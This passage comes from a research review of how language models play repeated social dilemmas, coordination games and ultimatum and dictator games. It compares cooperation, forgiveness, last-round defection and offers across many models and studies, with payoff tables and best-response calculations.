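| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
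| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 35.7% | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 8.3% | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These rates combine ten games and all opponents. Four of the games are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. One of the others, the El Farol bar game, is not a dilemma of this kind, since going to the bar is the better choice as long as fewer than 60% of players go. The results for the stronger models also come from few games. The 56.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 in round ten, for example, is 41 of 72 games.

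Averaging across opponents also hides how strongly a model reacts to each. GPT-5.4's overall cooperation rate of 48.4% looks moderate, but it cooperated 65% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5% after its opponent defected. This may be why *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a different pattern. Each of its 12 models either never cooperated or cooperated far more than people, who usually do so 20% to 50% of the time.

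Comparing a model's play directly with the benchmark requires separate results for each opponent. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has a suitable design, in which a model plays ten rounds with the standard payoffs against tit-for-tat, a random player, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. In its games between two models, however, if an answer is still unreadable after one retry, the program records it as a defection. This could set off retaliation even when neither model had chosen to defect.

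### Cooperating in the last round

People cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games, according to Affonso. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 56% to 59% of the time. These rates understate the models' willingness to cooperate with a friendly partner, because many of their opponents were hostile. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have treated the last round like any other. If it reacted to its opponents in round ten as it did in the rest of the game, its cooperation rate of 57% means that about 59% of them had cooperated in round nine.

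Against an unconditional cooperator, the stronger Claude models cooperated in every round of the standard game and earned 30 of a possible 50 points. Caution might explain the 18 points they gave up in the first nine rounds, but not the 2 they gave up in the tenth and last round.

Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, and adds that they may simply not apply backward induction. Plain altruism is a poor explanation, because a player who cares enough about the other's points to cooperate with a cooperator should also cooperate with a defector, and these models rarely did. A conditional cooperator would behave much as they did, and so would a model that copied its opponent's last move without considering the payoffs.

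Teo found a similar pattern in a public goods game with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when the prompt announced the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature setting. The model apparently associated a fixed end with lower contributions without computing when contributing stopped being useful.

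### Defecting in the last round

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same sudden drop. The best reply to tit-for-tat or grim trigger is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. The three models came close to this, although they did not always cooperate in the first nine rounds.

Affonso compares the pattern to a 1982 model by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in which selfish players cooperate until near the end to keep up a reputation as reciprocators. A simpler belief is also enough to explain it, since a selfish player that expects its opponent to return cooperation should cooperate until the last round and then defect.

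Defecting in the last round requires only the first step of backward induction. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the open model Mixtral reasoned in the last of three rounds that its partner probably had a cooperative strategy, and that it should defect because no rounds were left. The researchers call this a sophisticated understanding of backward induction, but full backward induction would have led Mixtral to defect from round one.

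GPT-5 Nano does play in line with the full argument, cooperating less than 3% of the time in every round. Always defecting is the equilibrium of the ten-round game and the best reply to three of the five fixed strategies, but it earns only about 14 points against tit-for-tat. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* points out that agents who predict only the next move and best-respond one round at a time should generally fail to sustain cooperation. To cooperate for selfish reasons, a player has to predict how its move will change the opponent's later ones.

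The goal in the prompt can determine how far ahead a model plans. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource worth 2 points. In equilibrium, two players each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5 after paying their bids. If both bid 0.1, they split the resource equally but earn 0.9 each. The best one-round reply to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns about 1.2, so low bids resemble cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

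When prompted to maximise their payoff for the current round only, Gemini Pro agents played best responses and reached the equilibrium. A second prompt covered ten rounds, described the advantage of low bids and included advice to punish exploitation. The agents then approached the best joint outcome. This shows that Gemini Pro can follow a plan for cooperation, but because the prompt described the strategy, it is little evidence of whether the model would have found one itself.

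Yao and colleagues fitted a formula in which the weight an agent puts on others' payoffs is proportional to the number of rounds left. This formula would not explain Gemini 3 Pro's play in the prisoner's dilemma. The weight would fall below 2/3, the level needed to cooperate with a partner who cooperates, by the middle of a ten-round game, but Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine.

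### Forgiveness after a defection

Affonso calls the Claude models strict reciprocators because they cooperated after cooperation and rarely after defection. The newer Gemini models are "grudge-holders", with forgiveness rates below 3%. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time after cooperation and 0.3% after defection. Van Duijn and colleagues report a similar pattern in GPT-4, which never cooperated again after a single defection.

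Affonso argues that the Claude models' forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% prevent a permanent return to mutual defection. But these rates may make little difference in a ten-round game. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were stuck in mutual defection and each cooperated 4.5% of the time, the chance that at least one cooperated would be 9% per round. It would take 11 rounds on average for either to cooperate, which is longer than the whole game. For two copies of Gemini 3 Flash, it would take about 167 rounds.

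Some earlier models forgave much more readily, sometimes when forgiving could not help them. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Always defecting is the best response to such opponents, because a player's moves don't affect their later ones. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 stayed forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated. With the standard payoffs, cooperating loses the most against an opponent who always cooperates, 2 points a round compared with defecting.

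### Changes between model generations

Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, an eightfold decline overall. The 33-fold decline Affonso reports is between GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline did not affect the whole family.

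By contrast, cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But it fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round ten as in round nine, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated equally often in both rounds.

Some of the differences between models come from their opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time, far less than Claude Opus 4.6, but the models it played against cooperated only half the time, compared with 72% for Opus's opponents. The two models still differ in how they respond to cooperation. After an opponent cooperated, Haiku cooperated only 69% of the time, compared with 93% for Opus.

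Instructions can change play more than a new model version does. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) prompted GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with a given attitude, such as aggressive or cooperative. The aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones about 3% of the time, while the cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other.

### Who can exploit whom

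Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows a player's strategy can gain at that player's expense. An unconditional cooperator is the most exploitable player in the benchmark table, since an opponent can score 50 points and leave it with none. Tit-for-tat is exploitable only in the last round, where an opponent who has cooperated nine times can defect and finish with 32 points to tit-for-tat's 27. A player that is hard to exploit does not necessarily play well. A constant defector is not exploitable at all, but against tit-for-tat it scores 18 points less than the best response would.

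The Claude models' replies resemble tit-for-tat with no defection in the last round, so a player with Gemini 3 Pro's habits could probably exploit them in round ten. Affonso did not have the Claude models play against Gemini 3 Pro.

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2% of the time) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3%). Defecting therefore earned an opponent more in the current round and also made Llama more likely to cooperate in the next. If these rates held in the standard game, a constant defector would earn 1.89 points per round against Llama, and a constant cooperator only 0.43. Against Claude Opus 4.6, a constant defector would earn 1.18 points per round and a constant cooperator 2.78.

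The Llama result is uncertain because Affonso combines rates across games. In the El Farol bar game, doing the opposite of what others do can be sensible, and a few such games could produce part of the pattern.

Tests against fixed opponents also reveal only the weaknesses those opponents exploit. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), a program searches for better opponent strategies over repeated play, guided only by the opponent's payoff. Agents that looked strong against fixed opponents could be reliably exploited by these adaptive ones. Models that do well against Affonso's 13 strategies may therefore still lose to an opponent that learns.

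### When longer memory reduces cooperation

Reciprocity requires memory, because a player cannot reward or punish moves it does not know about. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much memory helps. Copies of seven open models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The prompt included an instruction to aim for long-term rewards and a history of between zero and 80 past rounds.

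Gemma 3 12B, playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, cooperated in 2.7% of rounds when it had no history of play and in every round when it could see one past round. Both choices make sense for a selfish player, because the copies could punish defection only if they had a record of it. Mistral 7B cooperated 82% of the time even without any history.

Histories longer than two rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell the most, from 92.1% with two past rounds to 20.6% with 80. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 96.9% to 85.3%, while the other five models stayed at about 100%. Declines were more common in the other games. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but its rate in the public goods game fell from 75.4% to 4.0%.

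Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models that always cooperated, although in Affonso's experiment it cooperated only a fifth of the time. It played against a copy of itself, with no known last round and a stated long-term goal, so the two results may reflect different incentives as well as different prompts.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the length of the history or its contents caused the problem. In a trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the contents mattered. The models may have cooperated because the new record made the partner look trustworthy, or they may have copied the most common action in the record, as Llama-3-8B did in an earlier experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos.

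Written reasoning often reduced cooperation further. Llama 3.3 70B's largest drop in any one game was from 100% cooperation without reasoning to 6.9% with it. But reasoning about the future could raise cooperation. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on reasoning from the public goods game that emphasised long-term benefits. Its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then rose to 100% with every history of two or more rounds, although the training included no examples of that game.

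In 98% of the training examples, the reasoning ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the other player does. Liu and colleagues paired it with copies of itself, so they could not tell whether it would stop cooperating with a defector.

### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, calculated exact best responses for some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In their game, six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 in total, everyone keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all the remaining units with probability *p*.

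An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If the group reaches the target this way, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above 1/2.

In groups of copies, four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at every positive risk, usually close to the equal share. Strong risk aversion could explain this, since a player might contribute 20 units to avoid even a small chance of losing everything. It cannot explain contributions at zero risk, where there is no loss to prevent, or contributions after the pool has reached the target or can no longer reach it. The table gives the average number of units each player contributed in these situations.

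| | Zero risk | Zero risk, selfish goal stated | Wasted beside partners who give 0 | Wasted beside partners who give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The last two columns count only contributions made after the outcome was settled. Some of these wasted contributions may come from arithmetic errors, because the prompt did not show the running total. The second column shows how much contributions depend on the stated goal. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing at zero risk. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at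 high risk.

The researchers separately asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite whether contributing or keeping everything had the higher expected payoff. The models were usually right, and their answers changed correctly with the risk, but their contributions in the same games barely changed. This looks like another belief-action gap, although a very risk-averse player could give the same answers and still contribute.

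When the models each played with five programmed partners, they played exactly optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the best response was the equal share. The models did react to their partners. For four of the models, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to a best response when its partners always gave 4, contributing only 4.5 units in total. Qwen3-235B gave more when its partners gave nothing than when they were generous.

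Qwen3-235B's play also shows that last-round defection can be a habit. With five partners who gave their equal share, it usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing, so the group missed the target by 2 units. Contributing in round ten would have left it with a certain 20 units. Keeping all 22 gave an expected 22(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of losing everything if the group misses the target. Contributing was therefore better whenever *p* was above 1/11, which was true at every risk level in that experiment. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting in round ten is optimal. Qwen3-235B withheld its last contribution as often when the group needed it as when it did not.

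### Institutions that sustain cooperation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models cooperate when the rules make cooperation a best response. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 points for mutual cooperation or 1 for mutual defection, and gives a lone defector 3.

In the one-shot games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and Qwen3-30B almost always defected. Only GPT-4o often cooperated. In Affonso's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of last rounds, where a selfish player has the same reason to defect as in a one-shot game. The explicit instruction to maximise points may explain much of the difference, as it did for zero-risk contributions.

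The researchers then added four kinds of institution:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see the new partner's recent record. In a second version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. A good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player delegates, and never earns less than refusing.
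- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5 points, for example, cooperation becomes the better action whatever the other does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In theory, all four institutions can make full cooperation an equilibrium. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from universal defection (0%) to universal cooperation (100%). The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

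| | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **One-shot game** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 32% | Not tested |
| **Reputation, earlier partners' records too** | 23% | Not tested |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

The models usually justified their decisions by citing their own payoffs or using equilibrium reasoning. Selection raised cooperation by removing models that handled the rules badly, such as GPT-4o; no model learned to play better.

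Repetition supported cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma about equally well when the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This is consistent with best-response play, because with these payoffs cooperating is a best response to grim trigger whenever that chance is at least 1/2.

The models' responses to reputation are harder to reconcile with best responses. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a good reputation should then be worth less. Extra information about earlier partners reduced cooperation further, even though in theory it helps players tell justified punishment from unprovoked defection.

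Contracts helped the group most on average, but some models benefited more than others. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned under universal cooperation, which is possible because contracts transfer points between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

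## Coordination games

In a coordination game, each player wants to match the other, so its best action depends on what it expects the other to do. Such a game has several equilibria, and two players can still end up mismatched when each best responds to what it expects. Conditional cooperators in models of preference evolution face the same problem even when they recognise each other.

### The battle of the sexes

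In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers football and player 2 prefers ballet. Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, with player 1's points first:

| | Player 2: football | Player 2: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both players choosing football is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing ballet. If player 1 thinks player 2 will choose football with probability *q*, player 1's expected payoff is 10*q* from football and 7(1 − *q*) from ballet, so football is better when *q* is above 7/17, or about 41%.

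In a third equilibrium, each player picks their own favourite event with probability 10/17. They then match only 48% of the time and average 4.1 points each, less than the 7 a player gets when both always choose the other player's favourite.

Over several rounds, the players can take turns getting their preferred outcome and average 8.5 points each. Their combined score is no higher than if they always went to football, but they share it equally. Neither can gain by breaking the pattern, because matching the other player is the best response in every round.

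People do not always find this solution. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes a related game, the Battle of the Exes, in which two players must avoid each other while competing for the better of two rewards. In a 2016 experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone, pairs took turns much more often when they could watch each other move towards a reward before committing.

Players can fail to coordinate even when both best-respond. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's mixed strategy is a best response to the other's, but they choose different events 52% of the time because they share no convention for choosing one. Players can also fail to coordinate because one of them does not best-respond, either by predicting the other's choice wrongly or by predicting it correctly and not acting on the prediction (a belief-action gap).

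### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Sometimes the payoffs favour one equilibrium. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 distinction between payoff-dominant and risk-dominant equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives both players more than the other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium uses the action that does better against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin.

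In Affonso's standard stag hunt, two stag hunters get 4 points each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If only one player hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both to hunt the stag, but against a partner who chooses by coin toss, hunting the stag averages 2 points and hunting the hare averages 2.5. Hunting the stag has the higher expected score only if a player is at least 67% confident that the other will do the same. In Affonso's riskier version, the threshold is 75%.

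In the stag hunt, two cautious players who both choose the hare have coordinated, and each has played a best response, even though they earn half of what they would have earned from the stag. In the battle of the sexes, the payoffs give the pair no reason to choose football over ballet, so they need something else to coordinate on.

### GPT-4 and four other early models

Akata and colleagues published their final results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, but the models they tested date from 2022 and 2023. GPT-4, text-davinci-003, text-davinci-002, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B played one another and themselves in 1,224 ten-round games, covering six families of two-player, two-action games. The researchers divided each model's score by the most it could have earned if both players had always acted in its favour.

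| Game family | Llama 2 | davinci-002 | Claude 2 | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Win–win** (one outcome is best for both) | 92% | 99% | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma family** | 73% | 81% | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| **Unfair** (one player can always win) | 64% | 68% | 81% | 83% | 84% |
| **Cyclic** (no stable pair of actions) | 63% | 64% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| **Biased** (includes battle of the sexes) | 63% | 63% | 79% | 76% | 80% |
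| **Second-best** (both do better by settling for their second choice) | 49% | 47% | 74% | 69% | 76% |

These scores depend on the partner as well as the model, so they do not measure best response directly. Even perfect turn-taking in the battle of the sexes would score only 85%, because the players cannot both get their favourite outcome in the same round.

The researchers then had the models play against fixed strategies in two of the games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0. When one opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later one.

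Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving and selfish, but it was also the best response from round two onwards, since this opponent would cooperate whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 earned 90 of a possible 95 points. When the prompt disclosed the opponent's plan, GPT-4 defected throughout and earned all 95. But against an opponent who always cooperated, it cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, when defecting throughout would have earned 100.

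GPT-4 became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and began cooperating again in round three. Cooperating makes sense if the other player is likely to retaliate against defection, but against this opponent it earned GPT-4 fewer points than defecting would have.

### An opponent who takes turns

In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 faced an opponent who alternated between the two events, starting with GPT-4's favourite. As player 1, GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds. It matched the opponent in five of them and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 if it had followed the opponent's pattern.

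The wording did not cause the failure. GPT-4 still matched this opponent only half the time when the options were reordered or relabelled, or when points were replaced with dollars or coins. As the payoffs were gradually changed to favour ballet, GPT-4 switched from always choosing one event to always choosing the other.

In round ten, the last round, the opponent chose ballet and GPT-4 still chose football, its favourite. GPT-4 might have chosen football in earlier rounds in the hope that the opponent would give in later, but that doesn't explain its choice in the last round.

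The researchers tested whether GPT-4 had detected the pattern by asking it to predict the opponent's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round five when it was a player, and from round three when they presented the same game as one between two other players.

They then asked GPT-4 to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. As player 1, GPT-4 began alternating in round five and matched the opponent in eight rounds, for a total of 71 points. Predicting first recovered 21 of the 35 points GPT-4 had been losing. It still lost the other 14 in rounds two and four, before it could predict the pattern.

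GPT-4 made the correct prediction only when someone asked for it, so it may never have formed one in ordinary play. It may therefore have lost the 21 points because it made no prediction, although it appears to have had a correct one and not used it.

The method also did not always help. When GPT-4 played as player 2, who prefers ballet, predicting first reduced its matches with the alternating opponent from five rounds to three. When two copies of GPT-4 played each other, having both predict first helped them match in every round, but they always chose football instead of taking turns, so one earned 100 points and the other 70.

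Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people to play both games for ten rounds each. One group played plain GPT-4 and the other played the version that predicted first. The participants knew only that their opponent might be a person or a machine. In the battle of the sexes, people who played the version that predicted first coordinated with it more often than people who played plain GPT-4, and scored an estimated 0.74 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation was slightly more common with that version, but people's scores did not clearly differ. Nobody played another person, so the experiment does not show how either version compares with a human partner.

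### Coordination rates in newer models

The 25 models in Affonso's study, most of them newer than GPT-4, matched their partners' choices in 62% to 85% of rounds. These rates are weak evidence of whether the models have overcome GPT-4's problem. They are averages over six games, including matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to differ. They also treat both players hunting hare as no worse than both hunting stag, and don't reflect which player gets their favourite event.

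The nine strongest models played only against fixed opponents. In coordination games, these opponents always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated between the two. As player 1 in the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 matched them in 100%, 60% and 50% of rounds, respectively. Its average of 70% is well within the range of the newer models, even though it never followed the alternating pattern.

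*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four open models on 144 one-round games, 18 of which had two equilibria. In those 18 games, the three models that answered without reasoning first, two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, coordinated in 17% to 33% of pairings. GPT-OSS, which reasoned first, coordinated in 44% to 56%, and people in 47% to 53%. If reaching either equilibrium counts as coordination, players who tossed coins would coordinate in 50% of pairings.

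Limited foresight could explain why the first three models did worse than chance. Their choices best fit a level-1 player, who assumes the opponent picks at random and best-responds to that belief. In the battle of the sexes, such a player expects 5 points from its favourite event and 3.5 from the other, so it picks its favourite. Two level-1 players therefore always pick different events, because each best-responds to a wrong belief about the other.

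The models' internal states fit this explanation. Ferraz and colleagues used linear probes to identify which action the model's own payoffs favoured against a random opponent, but the probes did no better than chance at identifying which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. This result gives no evidence that the models took the opponent's incentives into account, though they may have represented those incentives in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

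### Copies of the same model

A model that knows it is playing a copy of itself could predict its partner's move by working out what it would do in the partner's place. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and had them play one-round games without communication. Their scale runs from −1, the worst possible combined payoff, to 1, the best possible, with 0 set at the combined payoff from the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

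The open models Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B did well in matching games, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt. But several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in an anti-coordination game, which rewards players for choosing differently. If such a game has two actions and pays nothing for choosing the same one, a score of −0.5 means that the copies differed only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins.

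A shared habit of favouring one action could produce both results, so success in anti-coordination games is better evidence that a model can predict its partner.

Two newer commercial models did much better in those games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. The researchers queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, so if the copies could see these numbers, they could have used them to break the symmetry and take different roles.

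The battle of the sexes remained difficult for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only about 0.5 to 0.6. Gemma 4 e4B, a small open model, scored −0.88, so its two copies nearly always chose different events, as happens when each player picks its own favourite. Model size did not predict performance across the games.

### Focal points

When players would get the same payoff from matching on any option, they can still coordinate by choosing one that stands out. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. For example, two people who must name the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100.

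*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) compared models with people from two earlier experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each experiment had about 50 participants and 14 multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. With four options, if 70% of players choose one and 10% choose each of the others, the score is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08.

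When told simply to pick an answer, seven open models agreed with one another more than people did. Those instructions did not mention matching, so the agreement must have come from shared habits. The models' lead shrank when both groups were told to guess another player's answer or to coordinate. On the Nottingham questions, people were clearly better than the models at coordinating.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list, even though the options had been shuffled. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to human levels or above. Their difficulty apparently came more from lacking a shared standard for choosing an answer than from reasoning too little.

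### Conventions between different players

In the experiment by Aharon and colleagues, models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* reports a more extreme case, in which models from four families never hunted the stag together without communication. Choosing the hare was still a best response for any model that expected the others to choose it. When they could send one-word messages, they succeeded slightly more than half the time, usually by sending the word "stag".

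Conventions can also develop through repeated play. In the naming game, agents meet in changing pairs and try to choose the same name. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends an experiment in which groups of models settled on shared names, which small committed minorities could overturn. Critics argued that it was trivial for a model to repeat a name that had just worked. The reply points out that the next partner is a different agent, which may have succeeded with another name, so repeating can slow agreement across the group.

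A convention that works within one group may not work outside it. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) had partners communicate about ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. Pairs of models and pairs of people both developed shared ways of referring to the figures, but pairs of one model and one person did not.

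## Ultimatum games and bargaining

The responder in an ultimatum game knows what it would get from accepting or rejecting, so its best response depends only on its preferences. The proposer, like a player in a coordination game, has to predict how the other player will respond.

### When rejecting money is a best response

A selfish responder accepts any positive offer. Suppose instead that the responder feels envy, losing α units of utility for every unit by which the proposer gets more. If the responder's share is *s*, the proposer keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth

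*s* − α(1 − 2*s*)

Rejecting is worth 0, so it is the better choice when *s* is below α/(1 + 2α). With α = 0.75, the cut-off is 0.75/2.5, or 30%. The cut-off is below one half for any α, so envy of this kind cannot explain why anyone would reject an equal split.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, give a typical human α of 0.6 to 1.0, which implies cut-offs of 27% to 33%. This fits Teo's report that people often reject offers below about 30%.

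An envious responder loses money whenever it rejects an offer. But a selfish proposer that can see the responder will reject anything below 30% will offer 30% instead of the minimum. This is the commitment effect again, and it disappears if the proposer cannot see the responder's preference.

A selfish proposer maximises the share it keeps times the chance of acceptance. If responders accept 20% offers half the time and 40% offers 95% of the time, the lower offer earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the pot on average and the higher one earns 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The more generous offer is therefore the selfish best response, unless responders accept the lower offer more than about 71% of the time.

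### What models offer

People offer 40% of the pot on average and reject 16% of offers, according to the meta-analyses cited in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Of the 12 open models that paper tested in August 2026, seven offered between 47% and 51%, three offered 20% to 22%, one offered 60%, and only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% and that OpenAI's newest models offered less.

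Whether those offers were too generous depends on what the responder would accept. The benchmark also gave each model a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, so we can compare the offers a model makes with the offers it accepts.

| | Average offer | Lowest tested offer it usually accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 22 | 10 | 12 |
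| **Qwen3-14B** | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 60 | 37 | 23 |

Qwen2.5-14B made nearly the most profitable offer when playing against a copy of itself, while Qwen2.5-7B gave away 23 points more than it needed to against its own copy. An offer of 50 would be a much smaller mistake against people, who reject low offers more often than Qwen3-8B does. The models may have made offers as if the responders were human.

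Gemma-7B shows the same mismatch. Corazzini and colleagues had it split pots of 2 to 10 units, and it offered 46% to 48% of the pot when the prompts gave the players genders. As a responder, it accepted almost any positive offer. The researchers estimated its guilt, the weight on its dislike of being ahead, at 0.54, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for people. Each unit a proposer gives up narrows its lead by two, so a guilt weight above 1/2 makes an equal split the best choice even if the responder would accept less. But the researchers inferred guilt from the average offer, and a selfish proposer who feared rejection could have offered as much.

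Their estimate of Gemma's envy (α = 0.45) is hard to reconcile with its play. A responder with that α would reject offers below 24% of the total, including 2 units out of 10, while a responder that accepts 1 unit out of 10 can have an α of at most 0.125. The broad pattern of strong guilt and weak envy still matches the estimates for GPT-4o by Lu, Dhanda and colleagues.

The dictator game separates generosity from fear of rejection, because the other player cannot reject the offer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran this game 100 times per model, alongside an ultimatum game in which the model named the lowest share it would accept. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers.

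| | Share given as dictator | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 50% | 10% |
| **o1** | 42% | 7% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 47% | 9% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | 30% | 8% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 49% | 10% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 28% | 22% |

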